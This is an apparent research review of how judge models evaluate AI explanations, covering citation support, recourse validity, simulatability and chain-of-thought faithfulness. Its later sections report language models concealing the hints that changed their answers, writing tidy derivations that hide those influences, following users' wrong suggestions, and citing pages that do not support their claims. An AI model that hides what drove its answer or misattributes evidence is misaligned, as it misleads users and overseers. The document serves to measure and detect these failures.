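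*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on about 220,000 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more often. Invented citations on true claims had the largest effect, raising the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. Perhaps a model that identifies a claim as true is less likely to dispute its citation. Legal claims were less affected, and the prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

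Khurana and colleagues measured what models do with claims and citations, which is only indirect evidence about how judges score explanations. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a test closer to grading, in which a language model adds fake studies and academic jargon to wrong answers and makes correct answers sound casual and hesitant. A judge that prefers the wrong answer might be responding to the fake studies or to the correct answer's hesitancy. The test measures how badly style can mislead a judge overall, but it can't isolate the effect of a fake reference.

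It is not yet known how strongly the newest judges respond to fake references, but the effect probably depends on how well the reference fits the claim. Anyone using a judge can test this by adding an invented citation to a claim and changing nothing else. If the accuracy score goes up, the judge is rewarding the appearance of evidence. The same method works for confident details, such as changing "the limit is about $36,000" to "the limit is exactly $36,000". Judges could easily miss the difference, as they missed most removed hedges in the test of overstated scientific claims.

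### Checking one claim at a time

Instead of relying on memory, the judge can check each claim separately against sources it is given. This procedure has four steps.

1. **Split the explanation into claims.** Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use an ordinary program to divide a report into sentences and find the citation for each. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it.
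2. **Retrieve the sources.** A program opens each link and extracts the text. This settles whether the source exists, provided that the program can reach it.
3. **Test the support.** A judge reads the claim beside the source. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), it gives a score of 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.
4. **Combine the results.** The same paper calculates both the average score and the share of claims with full support.

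A judge can check claims against a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Separately, they numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every complaint. This reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely affected how many errors it found.

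The writer of an explanation can make its citations easier to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it. A link to a paragraph takes less time to check than a link to a 60-page document.

Here is the full reply to the homeowner, split into ten claims. All of them cite pages on the city's website.

| Claim in the reply | What the cited page says | Score |
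| --- | --- | --- |
| The city runs the grant scheme | The same | 1 |
| It covers loft insulation | The same | 1 |
| It covers wall insulation | The same | 1 |
| The home must date from before 1990 | The same | 1 |
| Household income must be below $36,000 | The limit is $31,000 | −1 |
| Applicants need an energy certificate | The same | 1 |
| The installer must be on the city's list | The same | 1 |
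| The city pays the installer directly | The same | 1 |
| A decision takes about six weeks | The same | 1 |
| Applications close on June 30 | They close on May 31 | −1 |

The average support score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and 80% of the claims have full support. A judge that grades the whole reply from 1 to 5 on fluency, clarity, coherence, helpfulness and accuracy might give 5 for the first four. Even if it somehow knew that a fifth of the claims were false and gave 4 for accuracy, the average would be 4.8.

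The homeowner earns $34,000 and plans to apply in June, so either mistake would lose her the grant, even with eight correct claims in the reply. A better rule is to fail the reply if any claim that the reader's decision depends on lacks support. Judges of medical notes did better under a similar rule, when one missing critical fact was enough to flag a note.

Checking each claim also produces errors. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge claims from eleven datasets along with their sources, and it wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims. Its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 70% to 74% of the unsupported ones. A judge with those error rates would flag an average of 1.2 of the eight true claims in the reply and, if its errors are independent, would catch both false ones only about half the time. Still, its flags would give the homeowner, or whoever maintains the chatbot, a short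 list of claims to look up, whereas a score of 4.8 doesn't identify any.

### How well citation checking works

In an early test, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time when it checked citations from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the model was judging its own output, and the researchers warned against too much optimism. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested judges more broadly and concluded that the task was still very challenging. Onweller and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task scored 80%, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

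In 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, on claims from eleven datasets. The best balanced accuracy was 0.795, so these judges had not solved citation checking. That score is no higher than earlier ones, but the tests differ in difficulty and use different measures, so the comparison doesn't show that judges have stopped improving.

A much smaller entailment model, which only predicts whether one statement follows from another text, can sometimes replace a language-model judge. Kumar and colleagues used one to compare each claim in an answer with the retrieved passages. It found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for the language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase their sources more freely, it was barely better than chance.

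Researchers have used these methods to audit AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Onweller and colleagues checked reports from 14 models on questions drawn from a set of 130. For each citation, they asked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
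| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic would get a much too favorable impression. GPT-5.4 had a perfect record on links, but the pages it cited supported fewer than half of its claims.

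When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the unsupported claims probably arose when the models combined what they had read.

This audit counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The audit also applied one citation to several earlier sentences, and may have counted some that the citation wasn't meant to support. Other audits report higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude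 with search. It also cites a benchmark drawn from real users' requests, on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

The judge's errors also affect an audit's results. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, which is too few to estimate its error rates precisely. Suppose it passed 85% of supported claims and 28% of unsupported ones, in line with the rates in the ten-claim example. If s is the true share of supported claims, the judge would pass a share of 0.85s + 0.28(1 − s). A reported 77% would then correspond to a true share of about 86%, and a reported 39% to about 19%. The models would stay in the same order, but the real differences between them would be larger than those in the table.

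Many research agents consist of several models that pass their output to one another, so an error in the final report may have started at an earlier stage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through such systems. Most failures with stronger models happened when the coordinating model attached citations, while weaker models made things up at every stage. Fixes based on this diagnosis improved citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, by 3 to 7 percentage points. A judge that reads only the final report can detect a bad citation but can't tell which model to fix.

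### Where retrieval still fails

A judge model may be unable to open some sources. Onweller and colleagues counted paywalled pages as failed links, along with pages that had disappeared, but a reader with a subscription might find that a paywalled page fully supports the claim. A judge that can't open a source should therefore report that it couldn't check the claim, not that it found no support.

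Retrieving the wrong document can be worse than retrieving nothing. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a source of similar length from a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It also caught more real errors, but only because it flagged more of the text. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant ones did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

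A source can also be wrong even when it supports the claim. The city's page might be out of date, and a blog might repeat a rumor. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability. A judge could compare several sources, but this helps only if they are independent, because ten websites that copied the old income limit from one another provide no more evidence than one.

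A judge can misgrade recent facts even when it can search. If the city changed its limit this morning, a search engine may still return yesterday's page. Even a judge that has the new information may reject it because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructing judges to grade by the reference anyway. On questions about facts that change over time, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6% when the replacement was plausible, and from 97.1% to 64.3% when it was a random name or term.

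A judge can reasonably reject an absurd reference, but it would make the same mistake with a surprising fact that was true. GPT-5 lost at most three percentage points of accuracy on any of the four question sets, and letting a Qwen model reason before answering removed most of its losses. Size alone didn't help, since some larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones from the same family.

Available sources cannot settle every claim. A forecast that energy prices will rise next winter cannot be verified yet, and whether a grant is "worth the trouble" depends on the homeowner.

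## Whether a reader can act on the explanation or predict from it

The homeowner will find out how useful the chatbot's reply was when she applies for the grant. Usefulness depends on what a reader can do with an explanation, so researchers can test it by having a reader use the explanation and checking the result. The reader might act on its advice or predict what the explained model will do in other cases. A judge that only rates how useful an explanation seems has to guess how such a test would turn out.

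### A true reason that leads to a second denial

Arunkumar's study of denied requests tests whether advice could work. In its public housing example, a family has net assets over the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars it from admission. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B generated an explanation that the family's assets were over the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will turn it down for owning a home.

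The explanation lacks recourse validity because no change to the facts it cites would get the family admitted. Arunkumar's full definition also requires the request and all other facts to stay the same, so a student who is denied one grant and applies for a different one hasn't reversed the decision. Recourse validity differs from completeness, since 23% of the explanations that had recourse validity were incomplete.

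A program can work out from the rules and the case whether naming one reason will be enough:

1. Call a set of facts a reason if it forces the denial by itself and no smaller part of it does. The family has two reasons against it, its assets and its home.
2. To reverse the denial, the family has to remove every reason, because any one that remains is enough to deny the request.
3. Removing a reason means changing at least one of the facts in it.
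4. An explanation therefore has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason.

Naming a single reason therefore works only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other reason. Suppose a laboratory requires trainees to have a supervisor's signature and a safety course, and turns away a trainee who has neither. Being a trainee is part of both reasons, so an explanation that gives either rule has recourse validity, because joining the permanent staff would remove both reasons. The family's two reasons have no fact in common. The same is true of the applicant's two reasons in the loan letter, where the debt ratio and the lack of a guarantor form one reason and the small deposit forms the other.

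Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules into programs. Four of them control software permissions, and the other three cover US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when a denial had several reasons, an explanation that named only one would fail in at least 95% of cases, whichever reason it named. The exception was a set of permissions modeled on GitHub, where all the reasons involved the user's role. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants are denied for several reasons.

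Twenty language models then explained 210 denials that each had several reasons, and 11 of them, all small open models, also explained 210 denials that each had one reason. On the denials with several reasons, the share of explanations with recourse validity ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On denials with four or more reasons, even the five leading models averaged only 84%.

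### Asking a judge about truth or about the outcome

Checking whether an explanation names a real reason for a denial is a good test of recourse validity only when the denial has one reason. For the 11 small open models in the study, a program that made this check had an AUROC of 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several.

Arunkumar gave three judge models the case, the rules, the request and the explanation. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations of denials with several reasons. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall for the person who was denied.

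| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for truth | AUROC for recourse validity: truth rating | Outcome rating | Overall rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

All three judges had the rules, so their truth ratings failed because of the question they were asked, not because they lacked information. Asking about the outcome fixed this for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B, but Qwen3.8-27B apparently could not work out the answer.

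Qwen3.8-27B's overall rating was better at identifying explanations with recourse validity than its answer to the specific question about recourse validity. The model may have given higher ratings to explanations that named more facts. Counting the facts in each explanation alone gives an AUROC of 0.75.

The overall ratings also benefited from the question just before them. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question in a separate call, on 700 of the same explanations, the AUROC of its overall rating fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while that of its outcome rating stayed at about 0.97. An AUROC of 0.89 is still high, but the overall question hinted at usefulness by asking how good the explanation was for the person who was denied. The AUROC might be lower if the prompt asked only about "quality".

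When the rules are exact, a program can test the outcome without a judge. A judge is more useful when a rule needs interpretation, such as one that requires a "reasonable" excuse for a late claim. But then no program can check whether the judge is good enough, and Qwen3.8-27B's results show that a judge can be unreliable even when asked the right question.

### Whether the advice works as written

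An explanation can have recourse validity and still give bad advice. The laboratory's explanation passes because the trainee could join the staff, but most trainees would get the signature, come back, and then learn that they also need the safety course.

Arunkumar measured how much this matters by having three smaller models tell people exactly what to change. One of them, Qwen3-14B, then listed the changes each explanation proposed, and a program applied them to the request. The advice worked in 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the explanations had recourse validity. It worked 59% to 64% of the time when the explanation had recourse validity and at most 2% of the time when it didn't. Checking for recourse validity is therefore a good way to rule out useless advice, but advice that passes can still fail.

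Asking a model what the person should change increased recourse validity little, if at all. Asking it to name every rule behind the denial raised the share of explanations with recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had much room to improve. The longer explanations usually included more irrelevant facts.

In 86% of the possible public housing denials with several reasons, facts that the applicant can't change, such as certain convictions, are enough to force the denial, so no advice can help. The most useful explanation would tell the applicant this, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models did.

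### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability, the other kind of usefulness, matters to someone who has to decide when to rely on a model. A doctor who knows that a model gives great weight to age, for example, can be more careful with its verdicts on older patients. The usual test works like this:

1. The explained model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
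2. It also answers a related question, such as one about a similar patient who is older.
3. A reader sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. After many such questions, researchers compare the reader's accuracy in the two conditions.

The comparison is necessary because some predictions are easy. Even without the letter, anyone would expect a lender that refused an applicant with a debt ratio of 48% to refuse the same applicant at 60%.

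Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative value means the explanations misled the reader. Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as indirect evidence of faithfulness, but it directly measures how useful the explanations are to that reader.

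The study tested self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions were yes-or-no predictions about a person, such as whether an employee was likely to quit, and each related case differed in at most two facts. Five other language models acted as readers. Self-explanations from all 18 models helped the readers predict the model's answers to related cases, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. Perfect prediction was not always possible, because a model sometimes changes its answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36% and the highest possible gain was about 78%.

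Averages hide the cases where all five readers predicted wrongly after reading an explanation, which happened with about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

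Most of the readers' gain does not depend on a model's special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and the replacements produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Self-explanations were consistently better, by 2 to 4 percentage points of normalized gain.

### Where self-explanations don't help

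Self-explanations did not help readers make predictions in a study of less orderly tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Readers saw the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behavior.

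Five models of varying strength acted as readers. Self-explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, did not improve any reader's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on explanations backed by thousands of these experiments. The new explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. They were specific and confident but often wrong, and the strong readers had already predicted fairly well without them. One reader, Claude Opus 4.8, was also given tools that describe the explained model's internal activity, but its AUROC was about 0.81 with or without them.

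Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A prediction about an employee rests on a short list of facts, so an explanation only has to identify the ones that matter. A long conversation has many possible influences, and the real one may be as obscure as a parameter's name. Customer service chats and coding sessions are more like long conversations, so it would be risky to assume that a chatbot's self-explanations help people predict what it will do.

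The researchers also had a judge model score the explanations for correctness, but found this unreliable. An explanation often named something close to the edit that mattered without matching it exactly.

### Good writing and high ratings

A more fluent explanation isn't necessarily more useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then used different kinds of explanation to predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

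| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
| --- | --- |
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | About 2 |
| The most influential words, listed in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

The stiff template that quoted a sentence was far more useful than the polished rewrite, but a judge that scores fluency would probably rank the rewrite higher.

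Chains of thought improved predictions most, but partly because they explained the passage. In one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the follow-up question was about an Eastern one. The chain of thought included this mismatch, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The same information would help predict any careful model's answer. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18 points.

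*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a simple program's predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the main influences on each prediction into a short explanation. In an earlier study, judge models had given explanations the two models wrote with the same method average scores of 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Here, the same two models acted as readers and used the explanations in five experiments.

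| What the reader did | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the size of the prediction's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a separate experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the prediction | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize predictions based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

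None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. Three of the four are small improvements, though, and the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The readers always had the numbers that the explanation described, so the test measured only what the prose added. Someone who can't interpret those numbers might benefit more.

The clearest result is in the last row, where explanations did harm. The researchers had corrupted the data by making past electricity use implausibly low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. The explanations described the resulting predictions as if nothing were wrong. With an explanation, the readers were more likely to call both corrupted and sound predictions reliable, accepting the sound ones 98% of the time instead of 95%. They also became worse at telling the two apart. The AUROC of their yes-or-no verdicts, with corrupted predictions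 counted as positive, fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

The second experiment included a placebo, an explanation of a different week's prediction. Accuracy with the placebo was 45.8%. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that an explanation raised confidence whatever it contained. But these differences are small, the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first experiment an explanation did not significantly raise confidence among readers who already had the same numbers. The evidence about confidence is weaker than the evidence that good ratings don't guarantee usefulness.

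### Whether a model can stand in for a human reader

Most of these results come from language models acting as readers, and people might respond differently. *ConSim* (2025), which tests explanations on model readers, treats these readers as an approximation that allows much larger experiments, not as a replacement for people. It cites evidence that studies with models and studies with people tend to reach the same conclusions.

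*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a less reassuring direct comparison. Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Seeing each question a second time could account for some of the rise in confidence, but that rise is far larger than the change among the model readers in the energy study.

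In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model readers could decline to guess, which may account for part of both differences. Even so, someone who had tested only the models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

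The participants' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but sometimes a plausible detail misled people. Because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant predicted that the model would call police work dangerous. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that people in tests of this kind can also ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know. It also cites a 2023 study in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it supported predictions.

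There is also no single typical reader. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked AI agents to complete tasks, and concluded that the simulations were unreliable substitutes. Model readers differ too. Arunkumar had six models choose which facts to change after a denial that had several unrelated reasons. When the explanation gave every reason, the best model chose enough facts 96% of the time and the worst 11%. No model succeeded more than 4% of the time when the explanation gave only one reason.

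Arunkumar warns that this experiment is not evidence about how people behave. But the cause of the failure with a single reason would affect people too, because the explanation omits a fact they need and many of them can't learn it elsewhere. A model reader's success is harder to generalize, since it may depend on knowledge or patience that the intended readers lack. Developers can therefore use model readers to find explanations that are missing something essential, but they need to test the rest on the people who will read them.

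## Faithfulness to what produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still help someone act or predict. A judge model that reads only the text has less to go on when scoring faithfulness than when scoring any other property. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives a real example. Llama-3.1-8B got an algebra problem wrong, choosing E. When the prompt hinted at the correct answer, B, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A model that had solved the problem unaided could have written the same derivation, so a judge can't tell from reading it whether the answer came from the hint.

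Models also keep no record of their own computation to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates a self-explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, in which case the explanation is for a different answer than the model would otherwise have given.

### What the text can reveal

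Sometimes an explanation's text is enough to show that it is unfaithful. Suppose a user asks how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, and adds, "I think it's 60." The model writes that 3 × 40 = 120 and 120 / 20 = 6, and then answers 60. The written steps lead to 6, so something else must have produced the 60, probably the user's suggestion.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how often such clues appear. They trained small models to follow a user's suggestion, and ran each question with and without it to see when it changed the answer. Detectors then had to identify those cases using only the run with the suggestion. On school math problems, detectors that read the written steps could do as well as one that read the model's internal activations, because the steps and the answer often didn't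 match. On common-sense questions, the steps contained much less evidence of the suggestion's influence, since many lines of reasoning can plausibly lead to the same answer.

A mismatch suggests that the explanation is unfaithful but does not prove it, because the model may have used the right number and miscopied it in the steps. A match is even weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, as the tidy derivation of B showed.

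Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean the match itself, which a judge can check from the text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a model's steps logically support its answer, and Mittal and Arike use the word in much the same way. Rahman and colleagues had a judge sort responses into aligned, partially aligned and misaligned. The measure is useful because models with fewer aligned responses tended to memorize their training problems instead of learning methods that worked on new ones. But a judge using it would count the loan letter as aligned and miss the postcode.

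### The cue test

Researchers can test whether an explanation leaves out an influence by adding one themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models followed the cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

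Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint:

1. Run the model on the question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C", and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the explanation in each of these cases acknowledges the hint.

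The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Explanation mentions the hint | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hint changed the answer | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Hint didn't change the answer | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The hint affected 300 answers, and the explanations for 120 of them mention it, so the faithfulness rate is 40%. A judge that reads all 1,000 explanations can tell which ones mention the hint, but finding out whether the hint affected the answer takes a second run of the model without it. Without that run, the judge can identify the 810 explanations that don't mention the hint, but not the 180 of them that conceal its effect. If it called all 810 unfaithful, it would be wrong about 78% of them. A mention doesn't show that the hint affected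 the answer either. In 70 of the 190 explanations that mention it, the model may have considered the hint and rejected it.

In some versions of the test, a judge can usually tell whether the hint caused the answer by checking whether the two match. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly on its own, and hints at a wrong answer. The model would rarely arrive at that wrong answer without the hint, so a match almost proves that the hint caused it. Ferreira and colleagues hinted at the correct answer instead, which makes a match weaker evidence. One of their models got 63% of common-sense questions right without the hint and 96% with it, so roughly two-thirds of the answers that matched the hint would have been the same anyway.

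Outside an experiment, nobody has planted a hint, so a judge doesn't know which detail of the input to suspect. The loan file contains dozens of facts, and nothing in it shows that the applicant's postcode influenced the decision.

Even with the reruns, some answers may switch to the hinted one by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Young ran each version of a question once, at the setting that makes outputs most repeatable, but several runs of each would be safer. The test also checks only whether an explanation mentions the hint, so an explanation that passes may still omit other influences.

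### How much the result depends on the hint

In Young's main analysis, faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly mattered. The kind of hint mattered a lot. Models acknowledged the hint in 79% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, in 54% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and in 36% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

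DeepSeek-R1's overall faithfulness rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated between the two studies, and Young probably used a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint. A single faithfulness rate for a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints were used.

A judge's findings also depend on which text it reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the keywords appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer that a user would read. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A judge that read only the final answer would find a mention in 33% of cases, compared with 88%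 if it also read the chain of thought.

### Spotting the mention is harder than it looks

Different methods of checking whether an explanation acknowledges a hint give different results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three judge models. The third used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the explanation presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

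| Explained model | Phrase search | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The panel method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models for faithfulness and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked Qwen3.5-27B seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B third.

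The methods disagreed most on cases involving a professor's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the panel method counted the explanation as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened twice. Most of these explanations never reached the panel because the phrase search had already counted them as faithful. A typical one mentions that the professor suggested B, followed by a statement that the model's own careful analysis also leads to B.

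Young considers both readings defensible, since an explanation can be scored on whether it mentions the hint or on whether it admits to relying on it. The stricter reading seems better for faithfulness. In all these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the claim that its own analysis led to B is probably the unfaithful part. But Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes the more lenient judge. It accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgment of an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.

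Nobody labeled Young's cases by hand, so they can't show which method is most accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compared a judge, gpt-oss-20b, with human labels on 100 explanations from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The judge agreed with the labels 80% of the time about whether the explanation credited the hint. But only 36% of the explanations it said credited the hint did so according to the labels, and it found only 31% of those that did.

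These figures imply that about 16 of the 100 explanations acknowledged the hint. The judge found five of them and wrongly reported nine more, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.22. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. A judge based on GPT-4o agreed 87% of the time and raised only one false alarm, but it found just four of the 16. Newer judges may well do better, but the raw agreement rate would be a poor way to show it.

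### Judges tested on individual explanations

A faithfulness rate describes a model, whereas a user usually wants to know about one explanation. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, built a test for this from more than 1,000 chains of thought that four models had written about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They compared eleven methods of detecting the unfaithful ones. A judge instructed to assess faithfulness usually did best, with F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.79 depending on the explained model and the subject. (F1 here penalizes both missed cases and false accusations.)

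The interpretation of these scores depends on where the labels came from. Two experts read each question, chain of thought and answer, and decided whether the reasoning looked genuine. They relied on visible signs and didn't rerun the model. The most common signs were skipped steps and explanations that focused on the chosen answer and neglected the alternatives.

In one example, a model had to say what the word "coma" originally stood for. It explained that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", then correctly chose the option that "coma" didn't originally stand for anything. The experts labeled the explanation unfaithful because the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without saying why. That may be a flaw in the reasoning, but the model could have reached its answer in this muddled way, in which case the explanation would be faithful.

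The experts agreed closely with each other (kappas of 0.81 to 0.97), but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. The published prompt for judges describes the same signs as the experts' guidelines. A high score therefore mostly shows that a judge can read an explanation as the experts did, and a smooth derivation of a hinted answer could fool both the judge and the experts.

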